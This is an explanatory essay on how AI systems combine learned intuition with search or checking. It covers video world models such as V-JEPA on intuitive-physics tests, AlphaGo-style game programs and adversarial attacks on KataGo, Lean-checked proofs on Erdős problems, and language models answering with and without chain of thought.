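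## Everyday physics learned from video and action

Writers leave out much of what everyone already knows, as Cyc's developers found. Yann LeCun, for many years Meta's chief AI scientist, argues that text alone is therefore too poor a source of common sense. By his rough calculation in 2024, a four-year-old who has been awake for about 16,000 hours has taken in about 10¹⁵ bytes through the optic nerves, assuming they carry 20 million bytes a second. That is about fifty times as much as the text used to train the largest language models of the time.

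Most of those bytes are repetitive, which weakens the comparison. A child who stares at a wall for an hour receives billions of bytes and learns very little. People who are born blind also have common sense, so vision can't be essential. A better version of the argument is about experience in general. Song and colleagues describe the view that people develop basic cognitive skills by pursuing goals in the physical and social world, whereas language models learn passively from text and get no feedback from experience.

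Language models already answer many physical questions correctly, even if flawed benchmarks exaggerate how many. But a written question already describes the scene, whereas a robot in a kitchen has to work out for itself what is there and what matters.

### Measuring surprise

Infants can't answer questions, so psychologists show them two similar events, one possible and one impossible. For example, a ball rolls behind a screen and either comes out on the other side or never reappears. If infants look longer at the impossible event, researchers take this as a sign of surprise.

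A network that predicts video can take the same test. Its surprise is its prediction error, the distance between what it predicted and what the video then showed. Suppose a network describes each moment with three numbers (real ones use far more) and predicts 0.9, 0.2 and 0.4 for the moment when the ball should reappear. In the possible video the actual numbers are 0.7, 0.1 and 0.55, so the differences are 0.2, 0.1 and 0.15, and the average error is 0.15. In the impossible video they are 0, 0.3 and 0.05, and the average error is 0.45. Over the whole invented pair, the errors might be:

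| Moment | Possible video | Impossible video |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ball rolls towards the screen | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Ball is behind the screen | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Ball should reappear | 0.15 | 0.45 |
| Afterwards | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| Average | 0.12 | 0.20 |

The impossible video has the higher average, so the network gets this pair right. Guessing would be right half the time.

### V-JEPA

The best-known network in this research is V-JEPA, which LeCun and others developed at Meta. It learns from ordinary videos without labels:

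1. Software hides part of a video, such as one area of the picture over several frames.
2. A network called the encoder turns the visible part into a representation, which consists of long lists of numbers.
3. A second network, the predictor, estimates the representation of the hidden part.
4. A slowly changing copy of the encoder processes the complete video, which gives the actual representation of the hidden part.
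5. Training adjusts the encoder and predictor to reduce the difference between the two.

A network that predicts pixels has to predict the position of every leaf on a tree. V-JEPA's representation can leave out such details and keep what is predictable, such as the path of a car behind the tree. The slowly changing copy of the encoder helps prevent a trivial solution, in which the encoder outputs the same numbers for every video and every prediction is therefore perfect.

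In *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025) gave V-JEPA pairs of possible and impossible videos without training it for the test. It picked out the impossible one 98% of the time on IntPhys, a set of simple computer-made scenes. On two other sets it scored 66% and 62%. A network that predicted pixels, and two language models that accept video, did little better than untrained networks. Even a V-JEPA model trained on 128 hours of video scored above chance.

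Garrido and colleagues conclude that a system can learn intuitive physics without built-in core knowledge. Their evidence is good for object permanence, the knowledge that hidden things still exist, but much weaker for other principles. In a more detailed comparison, V-JEPA was not significantly better than untrained networks at collisions or solidity (the principle that objects can't pass through each other). The researchers also adjusted how much video V-JEPA saw before each prediction to get the best score for each principle, although they did the same for the systems they compared it with.

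### A harder version of the test

Several of the same researchers then built a harder benchmark, *IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025). It has realistic scenery and moving cameras, and objects stay out of sight for longer. Each scene comes in four versions. For example, a ball rolls straight down a path or changes course, with or without a brick obstacle in its way. Each movement is possible in one setting and impossible in the other, so a network can't do well just by treating one kind of movement as odd.

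| | IntPhys | IntPhys 2, main set |
| --- | --- | --- |
| V-JEPA | 98.3% | 53.8% |
| V-JEPA 2 | 87.2% | 57.5% |
| Cosmos-4B | 85.4% | 49.4% |
| VideoMAEv2, which predicts pixels | 59.4% | 53.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56.4% | 55.6% |
| People | – | 96.4% |

The models' scores are generous because Bordes and colleagues ran most models about a dozen times with different settings and reported the best result. Cosmos, a video generator from NVIDIA, reached 85% on the old test without V-JEPA's kind of learned representation, so that kind of representation may matter less than the first study suggested.

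A network may score low on IntPhys 2 even if it has learned the physical principle being tested. For example, if it doesn't retain information about an object behind a wall, it can't detect that the object has disappeared. However, testing what the networks represent more directly helps only a little. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) reports that classifiers trained on the internal features of video networks got roughly 55% to 68% of the IntPhys 2 videos right.

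Training on more video doesn't seem to help much. In *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data*, Su, LeGris and colleagues (2025) trained a V-JEPA model on 472 hours of video from head-mounted cameras worn by three young children. It scored 50% on IntPhys 2, while V-JEPA 2, trained on more than 3,500 times as much video, scored 52%.

### What the error responds to

Prediction error can also rise for reasons unrelated to physics. Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026), in *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*, animated a ball falling towards either a solid platform or an opening, and made it either stop or keep falling. V-JEPA 2's average errors were:

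| | Ball stops at platform height | Ball keeps falling |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Solid platform | Possible, higher error | Impossible, lower error |
| Opening | Impossible, higher error | Possible, lower error |

The error was higher whenever the ball stopped, whether or not anything was there to stop it. If the experiment had used only the opening, it would have looked like evidence that V-JEPA 2 understands gravity. A network that responds this way would score 50% on scenes built like those in IntPhys 2, which is close to V-JEPA 2's actual score. Hristov and colleagues also classified events as impossible when the error exceeded a fixed threshold, but this wrongly flagged about 69% of the possible clips.

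The model's prediction error may also come from a part of the picture unrelated to the violation. In the invented pair above, a flickering lamp in the impossible video could raise the average error as much as the missing ball does. Xu and Cai (2026), in *Probing Where Surprise Happens*, marked where and when each violation became visible and measured the error only there. On videos testing whether objects move continuously, this lowered the accuracy of the model trained on children's head-camera video from about 80% to 54%. The accuracy of a larger V-JEPA model trained on internet video rose from about 68% to 73%, so unrelated errors don't account for every success.

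### Realistic video and correct physics

Some developers hope that networks that generate video will serve as world models, because continuing a video correctly requires predicting what will happen. Motamed, Culp and colleagues (2025) tested how well video generators make such predictions in *Do generative video models understand physical principles?*, using a set of filmed experiments called Physics-IQ. In one, dominoes topple towards a rubber duck in the middle of the row. A generator gets the start of the film and has to produce the next five seconds. Software then compares where, when and how much things move in the generated video and the real one. The researchers filmed every experiment twice, and a score of 100 means the generated video matches the first take as well as the second take does.

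The best of the original models, Google's VideoPoet, scored 29.5. Given a film of a burning match being lowered into water, Runway Gen 3 generated a continuation in which a candle appeared and the match lit it. OpenAI's Sora made the most realistic videos, which Gemini 1.5 Pro could tell from real ones only 55.6% of the time, but Sora's physics score was the lowest, at 10.0. Realism and physics scores were not significantly correlated across the eight models tested, though eight models are too few to rule out a correlation. Sora lost points for cutting to new camera angles, which is more a failure to follow instructions than a failure of physics.

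*Physics-IQ Verified* (Rädsch, Asano and colleagues, 2026) found unclear prompts for 69 of the 198 test videos and unrelated movements in 59 of the recordings. It corrected these problems and changed the scoring, so its results are not directly comparable with the older ones.

| Date | Generator | Starts from | Score | Scoring |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| January 2025 | VideoPoet | Several frames | 29.5 | Original |
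| January 2025 | Sora | One image | 10.0 | Original |
| October 2025 | Sora 2, single run | One image | 42.8 | Original |
| January 2026 | A generator guided by a world model | Opening video | 62.0 | Original |
| April 2026 | Sora 2 | One image | 12.7 | Original |
| June 2026 | Grok Imagine Video (xAI) | One image | 34.8 | Revised |
| June 2026 | Wan 2.2 (Alibaba) | One image | 32.2 | Revised |
| September 2026 | Wan 2.2 with added descriptions of events | One image | 44.9 | Original |

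Sora 2's score fell by 30 points in six months on the same prompts. Rädsch and colleagues repeated the test to check the drop but don't explain it. The score of 62.0 comes from *Inference-time Physics Alignment of Video Generative Models with Latent World Models* (2026), which uses a world model to steer a generator and choose among its candidate videos. The score of 44.9, up from 38.3 for Wan 2.2 alone, comes from *Physically Plausible Video Generation via Visual-Semantic Chain-of-Events Conditioning* (2026).

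A generator may score higher on Physics-IQ without basing its prediction on the details that decide the outcome. *The Flip Test* (Luo, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses 300 pairs of almost identical images to check whether generators use those details. For example, a box might rest just far enough onto a table to stay there in one image, and just too far over the edge in the other. A generator solves a pair only if it shows the right outcome for both images. Random guessing would solve 25% of pairs, and always showing the same outcome would solve none.

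The best of 11 generators, Google's Gemini Omni Flash 1.1, solved 31.3% of the realistic pairs and no more than 5.3% of the simulated ones, for an average of 18.3%. Most generators scored below chance because they usually showed the same outcome for both images. They were no more likely to change the outcome when the difference between the images crossed the tipping point than when an equally large difference should have had no effect on the outcome.

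When the prompt stated the correct outcome, the same Gemini model solved 73.7% of the pairs, under slightly more lenient marking. It could therefore often draw the correct outcome but couldn't work out for itself which one that was. Gemini 4 Argon, which looks at an image and answers in words, solved 87.3% of the realistic pairs. Argon also learned from images, so its result doesn't support learning from text alone. But it is strong evidence against the idea that training a network to continue videos is enough to teach it physics. LeCun might well agree, since V-JEPA is his alternative to predicting pixels, but Luo and colleagues did not test it.

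### What a physics engine needs to know

A physics engine is a program that calculates motion from explicit equations, so it is a symbolic system. Someone has to give it the shape, size, position, mass and speed of each object, and the amount of friction. It can then make precise predictions about scenes that nobody has filmed. For example, a box 20 centimetres long with evenly spread weight tips off a table once it hangs more than 10 centimetres over the edge. The engine predicts that the box will stay on the table at 9.8 centimetres and fall at 10.2.

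A measurement error of half a centimetre could reverse that answer. To account for this, the system can run the engine many times with slightly different positions. If the box falls in 70 of 100 runs, the system can report a 70% chance that it will fall. ADEPT, an earlier system that Xu and Cai describe, similarly combines rough descriptions of objects with probabilistic physics. Its developers compared its measure of surprise with people's judgements. PLATO, a related system, learns from video how to describe objects and predict how they will behave.

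Measurement was also the hard part in Luo and colleagues' tests of Argon. Close to the tipping point in simulated scenes, Argon's direct answers were right only 38% of the time. When it wrote code to measure the image first, it got over 99% of all the simulated test images right. Adding a physics engine after the measurement changed only 4 of 761 predictions and took about ten minutes per image. In these tests a single quantity, such as the overhang, usually decided the outcome. The engine would probably be more useful for problems like predicting where ten colliding balls will end up, which takes a lot of calculation even from perfect measurements.

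Some facts aren't visible in the picture. If there is a hammer in one end of the box, the box will tip at a different point. A person who suspects this can check by pushing the box gently.

### Learning and planning with actions

Su and colleagues suggest that action may be what is missing, because children can compare their own movements with what they then see. They didn't test this, but other researchers have trained world models that take an action as input and predict its result. One of these, *LeWorldModel* (2026), assigns higher surprise to frames in which an object suddenly jumps to another place. Hristov and colleagues tested it and two others in simple simulations. All three had larger errors when given the wrong action, so they use the action input. Their errors also rose when only the colours changed.

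Meta's researchers adapted V-JEPA 2 to control a robot arm. They kept the encoder that had learned from internet video and trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of robot video, together with records of the arm's movements. To pick up a cup, the system works like this:

1. The encoder turns the current camera image and a picture of the goal into representations.
2. The software proposes many short sequences of arm movements.
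3. The predictor estimates the representation that each sequence would lead to.
4. The software measures how far each estimate is from the goal, keeps the best sequences and tries variations of them.
5. The arm makes the first movement of the best sequence, takes a new image and starts again.

This is a search like the earlier one for programs, except that the candidates are movements and a neural network predicts the effect of each. The distance to the goal is calculated in much the same way as surprise. A planner only has to rank possible movements, so it can work with errors that would be useless for deciding whether an event is impossible. Sensitivity to colour could still cause problems, for example if the light changes after someone takes the goal picture.

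Meta, which developed the system, reported success rates of 65% to 80% for picking up and placing unfamiliar objects in labs that were not in the training data. The tests used a fixed arm at a table, and the system received pictures of the intermediate goals.

An unfamiliar home is much harder, since the robot has to move around, find things and carry out a long series of steps. In 2025 the company Physical Intelligence reported that robots running its π0.5 model could do chores such as putting dishes in a sink in homes that were not in the training data. The company ran these tests itself and gave credit for partly finished tasks, so its scores are not the share of chores that a robot completed. The results are also more than a year old, and robots may have improved since. π0.5 chooses its movements without predicting video. It was first trained on images and text from the web, then learned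 to act from recordings of robots, many of them in homes. Its knowledge of what a dish is and where dishes go could therefore come partly from text, while its ability to grasp one had to come from examples of movement.

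## Learned intuition that guides search in games and proofs

The robot planner built on V-JEPA 2 proposes movements and then checks them against a prediction. The strongest game-playing programs also propose moves and check them, and their developers have measured how much each part contributes. The idea draws heavily on research into how chess masters find their moves.

### What a chess master sees

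The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot found that chess masters search through about as many possibilities as weaker players, or fewer, but are much better at coming up with the right moves to consider. Chase and Simon (1973), in *Perception in Chess*, tried to find out what masters see that other players don't. They showed a master, a good club player and a beginner positions from real games for five seconds, then had them rebuild each one from memory. In middle-game positions with about 25 pieces, the master put about 16 on the right squares, the club player eight and the beginner four. When the pieces were scattered at random, the master's advantage disappeared, and all three players did worse than the beginner had with the real positions.

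Chase and Simon concluded that chess masters don't have better memories in general. Like other people, they can hold only about five items in mind at once, but their items are chunks, familiar groups of four or five pieces such as a castled king with the pawns in front of it.

The experiment had only three players, and its result for random positions turned out to be slightly wrong. Gobet and Simon combined many such experiments in 1996 and found that experts keep a small advantage even in random positions. The Psychonomic Society's *Chunks amidst the ruins of Giuoco Pianissimo* explains that a random board contains a few familiar groups of pieces by chance, so the correction fits the theory quite well.

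Programs that model this kind of memory are symbolic. They apply a series of tests to a group of pieces, such as whether a white king is on a certain square, until they reach a stored chunk. The chunks seem fairly concrete. People remember the mirror image of a normal position less well than the position itself, which suggests that each chunk is tied to particular squares.

Chess programs such as Deep Blue, which beat the world champion in 1997, and early versions of Stockfish scored each position using expert-chosen features, such as pawn structure and king safety. They made up for these crude scores by searching enormous numbers of positions.

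### How AlphaGo divided the work

A Go player has about 250 legal moves at each turn and a game lasts about 150 moves, so there are roughly 10³⁶⁰ possible sequences, too many to search exhaustively. AlphaGo, from Google DeepMind, used two neural networks to shorten the search. Its policy network gave every legal move a probability, so the program could consider fewer moves. Its value network estimated who was winning, so the program didn't have to look as far ahead.

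*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes how AlphaGo's networks were trained. The policy network first learned to predict experts' moves from 30 million positions, and got 57% right. A copy then improved by playing against earlier versions of itself. The value network learned to predict the winners of such games. Without any search, the improved policy network won 85% of its games against Pachi, a strong program that ran 100,000 simulations per move. The full AlphaGo beat the European champion 5–0 in 2015 and Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, 4–1 in 2016.

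Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, has one network with two outputs, one for moves and one for the likely winner. It learned without human games:

1. The program plays against itself, searching before every move.
2. It records how often the search tried each move, and who won the game.
3. Training adjusts the network to predict both.
4. The improved network guides the search in the next games.

The network therefore learns to immediately give the answer that the search needed 1,600 simulations to reach. Chase and Simon describe human practice similarly, as fast perception replacing slow, conscious deduction.

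AlphaZero applied the method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess) as well. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports that it beat the chess program Stockfish in a 100-game match, with 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses. AlphaZero searched more selectively, examining 80,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 70 million. But it did far more calculation on each position, so the match does not show that it needed less computing.

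The method is general, but the intuition it produces is specific to one game. DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, and the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that a network trained for chess cannot play Go well.

### Choosing which move to examine

Each simulation starts from the current position and follows one move after another until it reaches a position that is new to the search. The network evaluates that position once, and the program updates the average value of every move on the path. At each step it follows the move with the highest score. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, give the formula, where c is a constant that sets how much the program explores:

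score = average value + c × suggested probability × √(visits to all moves) ÷ (1 + visits to this move)

Suppose there are two legal moves, c is 1 and the search has made 100 visits. Values run from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win.

| Move | Suggested probability | Visits | Average value | Bonus | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 80% | 91 | 0.30 | 0.8 × 10 ÷ 92 = 0.09 | 0.39 |
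| B | 20% | 9 | 0.25 | 0.2 × 10 ÷ 10 = 0.20 | 0.45 |

Move A looks better so far, but the program examines B next because it has hardly explored B. If this visit leads to a bad position worth −0.75, B's average falls to 0.15 and its bonus to 0.18. Its score is then 0.33, so the search returns to A. In a real game, the program plays the move it has visited most once the search ends.

A bad suggestion from the network can hide a good move for a long time. If it had given B only 2%, and A's average stayed at 0.30, the search would not try B even once until it had visited A more than 300 times. (AlphaGo Zero gives unvisited moves a starting value of zero.)

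To measure what search adds, DeepMind also had AlphaGo Zero's network play without it, always choosing the most probable move. It had a rating of 3,055, slightly below the version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion. With search, AlphaGo Zero's rating was 5,185, over 2,000 points higher. On this scale, a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games. The network alone played at a professional level, but superhuman play required both the network and the search.

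### Chess without search

A better network might need less search. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, tested this in chess. They took 10 million games from the website Lichess and had Stockfish 16 estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in every position. The resulting 15.3 billion estimates would have taken one copy of Stockfish about 24 years. They trained a transformer with 270 million parameters to predict these estimates. To play, the transformer predicts a value for each legal move and picks the move with the highest value, without considering the opponent's replies.

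The network reached a Lichess blitz rating of 2895 against people, which Ruoss and colleagues describe as grandmaster level. But blitz gives people little time to calculate, which favours a player that relies on recognition. The network also solved 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles. Only 1.33% of the puzzle positions were in its training data, so it cannot have memorised most of the answers.

Against other programs, its rating was only 2299, over 400 points below the version of Stockfish that supplied its training data. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that people resign in lost positions while programs play on, that programs punish occasional tactical mistakes more severely, and that ratings from the two groups of opponents may not be comparable.

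The first explanation involves the network's inability to tell a quick win from a slow one when it is winning easily, because many moves then have a predicted value near 100%. In one game, a smaller version could have forced checkmate in three moves but played a line that took five. The network also has no record of its earlier moves, so it may switch between winning plans until it makes a mistake. To prevent this, the researchers let Stockfish choose among the top five moves when all of them were almost certain to win, so some of the moves behind the rating came from a search.

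The network also takes only the current board as input, so it can't detect when a position is about to occur for the third time and make the game a draw. The researchers had to add a separate check for this repetition.

Without search, networks that learn from self-play can play even better than this one. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) describes BT4, a network from the open-source Leela project that plays at grandmaster level without search.

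In one test, BT4 won all five of its games against a player rated above 2100, but five games are weak evidence for the "grandmaster" label. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) describes a more interesting example, in which another Leela network recognised a fortress, a position where the weaker side can hold out indefinitely, and found the only move that saved the game.

### Where recognition fails

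KataGo, an open-source Go program built on the same principles as AlphaZero, is far stronger than any person. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes how researchers trained another program purely to find KataGo's weaknesses. That program won by letting KataGo surround a group of its stones with a ring, then surrounding the ring. KataGo did not detect the danger to the ring until it was too late. It lost even when its search made ten million visits per move. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the technique and beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

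Amateurs can handle these positions by following the ring around the board and counting its remaining free points. Search doesn't correct KataGo's mistake because it uses the same network to evaluate the positions it reaches. If the network rates the ring as safe in all of them, more searching mostly repeats the mistake.

KataGo's developer later added such positions to its training. According to *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), this made the attack harder, but researchers could still train new opponents that won more than half of their games with differently shaped rings, which people would also find easy to handle.

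Go, like chess, satisfies both of Kahneman and Klein's conditions for trusting an intuition. But a program that practises against itself learns only about the positions its own style of play produces, and these rings of stones were probably rare among them. Even after millions of games, the program can therefore have gaps that a beginner would not. A chess master's memory is similarly limited on random boards, although a master who meets a strange position can stop and work it out.

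### From games to geometry

AlphaGeometry, which Google DeepMind introduced in January 2024, applies a similar division of labour to olympiad geometry problems. A symbolic deduction engine applies the rules of geometry to a diagram and lists everything that follows. Many proofs also need a point or line that the problem doesn't mention. There are infinitely many to choose from, so a language model suggests one.

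For example, take a triangle ABC in which AB and AC are equal. The task is to prove that the angles at B and C are equal too:

1. The engine looks for consequences of AB = AC but does not reach the goal.
2. The language model suggests adding M, the midpoint of BC.
3. The engine finds that triangles ABM and ACM have three pairs of equal sides, so they are congruent.
4. The angles at B and C are therefore equal.

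If AlphaGeometry's language model suggested a useless point, the engine would waste some time but could not produce a false proof. AlphaGeometry solved 25 of 30 olympiad problems, and its engine solved 14 without the language model, which is good evidence that the suggestions mattered. The model learned from millions of artificial theorems and proofs that the engine had helped to generate, much as AlphaGo Zero's network learned from the program's own searches.

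### Sixty-eight open problems

For most of mathematics, no engine can list everything that follows from a set of premises. But proofs can be written in Lean, a programming language with a small program called the kernel that checks every step. A language model can therefore search for an argument by any method and write it in Lean, and the kernel will determine whether it is valid.

In 2026, AI companies announced several solutions to famous open problems, either this way or with ordinary written proofs. Quanta Magazine quotes the mathematician Noga Alon saying that these models are "changing dramatically the way mathematical research is being done". But the announcements don't show how often the models fail. To measure this, *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) gave five models the same 68 conjectures, all open in August 2026. Most come from the hundreds of problems that Paul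 Erdős posed. Bloom, who runs a website about Erdős's problems, chose those he thought most interesting and difficult. Each model got one attempt per conjecture, limited to $300 and 72 hours.

A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra resolved two of the 68, and the other four models resolved none. Astra's prices were not yet public, so the software let it spend more than $500 on most failed attempts. Adamczewski and Bloom corrected for this by excluding a third solution, which cost $405.

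With larger budgets and repeated attempts, Astra resolved five of the conjectures, at a total cost of over $220,000. It succeeded in all six attempts at one of them but in one of three attempts at two others. Another 172 attempts at 56 of the remaining conjectures all failed.

The excluded solution disproves a conjecture that Erdős made in 1931 about sets of whole numbers in which no two different selections have the same sum. The set 1, 2, 4, 8 has this property, and so does 3, 5, 6, 7, whose largest number is smaller. Erdős thought that the largest number in such a set of n numbers always had to be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ, but Astra proved that there is no such fraction.

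Outsiders soon solved more of the problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the benchmark's web page, lists 17 of the 68 as solved by 29 October, many of them in OpenAI's release of more than 700 proofs. This suggests that the 3% score was quickly outdated as a measure of what AI can do. The list doesn't give a new success rate, because it includes solutions by anyone, with any amount of computing or human help.

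These results are evidence for combining proposals with checking, but they are weaker evidence about intuition. AlphaGo's policy network suggests a move in a few milliseconds, whereas Astra spent 15 or 16 hours on each of its two benchmark solutions, writing long chains of thought, running code and revising failed proofs. Fast recognition probably helped Astra choose which ideas to try, but nobody has measured its contribution separately, the way DeepMind did for Go.

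### Why a checker matters

As in guided program search, a model that seldom succeeds can still be useful if a reliable checker tests its output. If one in 50 of a model's proofs is correct, Lean can identify it. Without a checker, somebody has to read 50 arguments that may all look convincing. In another project that Adamczewski and Bloom describe, thirty expert referees reviewed just 39 written proofs.

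A checker can also supply training data, since developers can reward a model for every proof that passes. Game rules do the same for AlphaZero by determining who won. But they determine the winner only when a game is finished, so during a search the program still depends on the network's estimates of unfinished games, which is how KataGo's mistake about the rings could persist through ten million visits. Lean's kernel checks every step of a proof without relying on the model's estimates. For a business plan or a medical diagnosis, the only complete check may be to wait and see what happens.

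Even with Lean, a mathematician has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem, as SiliconANGLE (2026) points out. Writing a proof in Lean can also be much harder than finding it. According to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), an 18-page proof by an OpenAI model became 1.2 million lines of Lean, mainly because it used an advanced result that nobody had formalised. A model may therefore fail the benchmark even if it has found the right idea.

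A checker also cannot show whether a result is new. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems, but it had only found solutions that others had already published. Lean cannot choose the problem either. Adamczewski and Bloom note that finding the right question is often the harder part of research, and in their benchmark Erdős and Bloom had already found the questions.

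## Language models' answers without step-by-step reasoning

AlphaGo Zero's network could choose a move without search, and a language model can likewise answer a question without writing intermediate steps. A reasoning model's chain of thought serves roughly the same purpose as search in Go, so researchers can remove it and measure how well the network performs without it.

### What fits before the first word

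A language model calculates each word or word fragment by passing the text through a fixed number of layers (64 in Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-32B). Each layer updates the numbers for every position in the text, using the previous layer's output for that position and the earlier ones. A longer question gives each layer more to process at once, but it doesn't add layers. If each step of a calculation depends on the previous one, the model can therefore do only a limited number of steps before it has to produce its first word.

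A chain of thought avoids this limit because the model reads what it has already written. If a 64-layer model writes 500 fragments before it answers, the calculation can run through up to 32,000 layers in sequence.

In *Ceiling of a Task*, He, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers solely on a puzzle in which an object goes through a series of rotations and the solver has to name its final orientation out of 60. The order of the rotations matters, so the solver can't just add them up. When the networks had to answer immediately, one with two layers could follow about 8 rotations, one with four layers about 30, and one with eight layers about 110. A four-layer network that wrote down the orientation after every rotation was right every time, even with 128 rotations. When the researchers replaced the written orientations with meaningless filler, it was right about one time in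 60, the same as guessing. Networks that skipped some of the intermediate orientations also did no better than guessing.

He and colleagues then described the rotations in English to larger, general-purpose Qwen models. The best model solved 62% of four-rotation puzzles with chain of thought, but no model solved more than 3% without it. A four-layer network can be trained to follow 30 rotations, so the large models must have had enough layers for four. They had apparently never learned to do this task in one pass. Real models can therefore fail well below the theoretical limit. Kurtulush (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, makes a similar point about another proof of such a limit, which applies only to prompts far longer than anyone could write.

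Theorists also disagree about which tasks a model can't do in one pass. *Reasoning About Reasoning* (Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues, 2026) analyses a simplified transformer that needs a chain of reasoning proportional to a list's length to decide whether the list contains more ones than zeros. In He and colleagues' mathematical model, a single layer can count the whole list. The two models make different assumptions about how much information a transformer can gather while it produces one word. The length of OpenAI's GPT-5.2's reasoning did grow in proportion to the list, which fits the first model's stricter assumption. But models often write more than they need to, so this doesn't settle the question.

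### The bat and the ball

Psychologists use the Cognitive Reflection Test to see whether people check the first answer that comes to mind. Its best-known question is the earlier one about the bat and the ball. The tempting answer, ten cents, comes from subtracting the one-dollar price difference from the total of $1.10, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. If the ball costs b dollars:

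b + (b + 1.00) = 1.10

2b = 0.10

b = 0.05

The calculation has so few steps that the network should have enough layers for it. The result depends on whether the wording leads the network to the subtraction or to the right answer.

The original question and its answer appear on many websites, so a model can get it right from memory. For *Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models* (2023), Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski therefore wrote 150 new versions of the test's three questions. In one, from their 2022 preprint *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models*, a potato and a camera cost $1.40 together and the potato costs a dollar more than the camera. They gave the questions to ten OpenAI models and 455 people.

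| | Correct | Tempting wrong answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3 (davinci-003) | 5% | 80% |
| GPT-3, told to use algebra | 28% | 29% |
| ChatGPT with GPT-3.5 | 59% | 15% |
| ChatGPT with GPT-4 | 96% | 0% |
| ChatGPT with GPT-4, told not to explain | 88% | 10% |
| People | 38% | 55% |

The remaining answers were wrong in other ways, such as "a lot". The smallest and oldest models mostly gave answers like these because they couldn't follow the question. GPT-3 understood it well enough to fall into the trap, and did so more often than people did. The ChatGPT models usually wrote out their reasoning without being asked, which helps explain their improvement. But GPT-4 still got 88% right when it had to give the shortest possible answer, and stopping GPT-3.5 from explaining made no significant difference to its score.

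Hagendorff and colleagues conclude that the later models had "well developed intuitions". As support, they show that GPT-3 could acquire something similar from examples. It initially got no questions of the bat-and-ball type right, but after seeing 30 solved ones it got 78% of new ones right. However, every question of this type can be solved by subtracting the price difference from the total and halving the result. Because the questions were reworded, a model could not have relied on remembering particular answers, but it could still have learned the formula and the wording that goes with it.

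In *Human-Like Intuitive Behavior and Reasoning Biases Emerged in Language Models*, Hagendorff and Fabi (2023) removed the phrase "more than" from the questions, and GPT-3 then got every one right, so the phrase, not the arithmetic, had caused its errors. The same change would be a good test of whether a newer model applies the "more than" formula even where it doesn't fit. If a potato and a camera cost $1.40 together and the potato costs $1, the camera costs 40 cents, but a model that still applies the formula will answer 20 cents.

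These results are now mostly of historical interest, since GPT-4 came out in 2023. Newer tests use other kinds of traps, such as the question about whether to walk or sail to a boat repair. *Illusions of reflection* (2025) has models write new questions for the Cognitive Reflection Test instead of answering them. Each question must have a tempting wrong answer and exactly one correct answer, and must differ substantially from the published questions. After a failure, the model explains what went wrong and tries again. The study reports systematic failures, so a model that avoids the familiar traps may still be unable to write new ones.

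### Mathematics without any working

Kurtulush compared direct answers with written reasoning on a larger scale, using three open-weight models that don't reason privately before they reply. For direct answers, he limited the models to 32 tokens of output, or 64 for the contest mathematics. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, with direct answers first.

| Test | Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | Qwen 2.5, 32 billion |
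| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| School word problems (GSM8K) | 14 → 74 | 23 → 91 | 40 → 94 |
| Contest mathematics (MATH) | 5 → 63 | 17 → 84 | 32 → 87 |
| Questions from 57 subjects (MMLU) | 69 → 71 | 74 → 79 | 82 → 84 |
| Science questions (ARC-Challenge, unrelated to Chollet's ARC) | 82 → 86 | 91 → 91 | 95 → 95 |

Writing out the steps made a large difference in mathematics and almost none on the other tests, which mostly require a model to recognise a fact. Mathematics scores fell as problems required more steps, but only when the models answered directly. One would expect this if a model can carry out only a few steps in a single pass. Kurtulush warns that the high direct scores on the science questions may partly reflect contamination.

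*Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) reports that models with little or no reasoning did very well on addition and averages but very badly on multiplication and division. Reasoning models did better, but used between 5,000 and 30,000 tokens for one calculation.

In *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026), models got about 20% of simpler problems right in several languages before writing any reasoning. The paper roughly concludes that step-by-step reasoning may help by giving a model room to express an answer it already has. That wouldn't explain the benefit on the other 80% of problems, and the effect mostly disappeared on problems from the AIME, a difficult American school competition.

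The results of He et al. also count against this explanation. They let Qwen3-32B reason about AIME problems, cut its chain short and made it answer. Given half of the chain, it got 33% of the problems right, and that half already contained the answer in 38% of cases. Given three quarters, it got 60% right, and the answer was already there in 68% of cases. If the model could have answered correctly from the start, cutting the chain would have lowered its score much less. Four models also lost between 52 and 60 percentage points on MATH-500, another set of contest problems, when the researchers replaced their whole chains with filler. The largest model still got a third of the problems right with filler, compared with 13% for the weakest, but the chain added about as much to its score as to the other models' scores.

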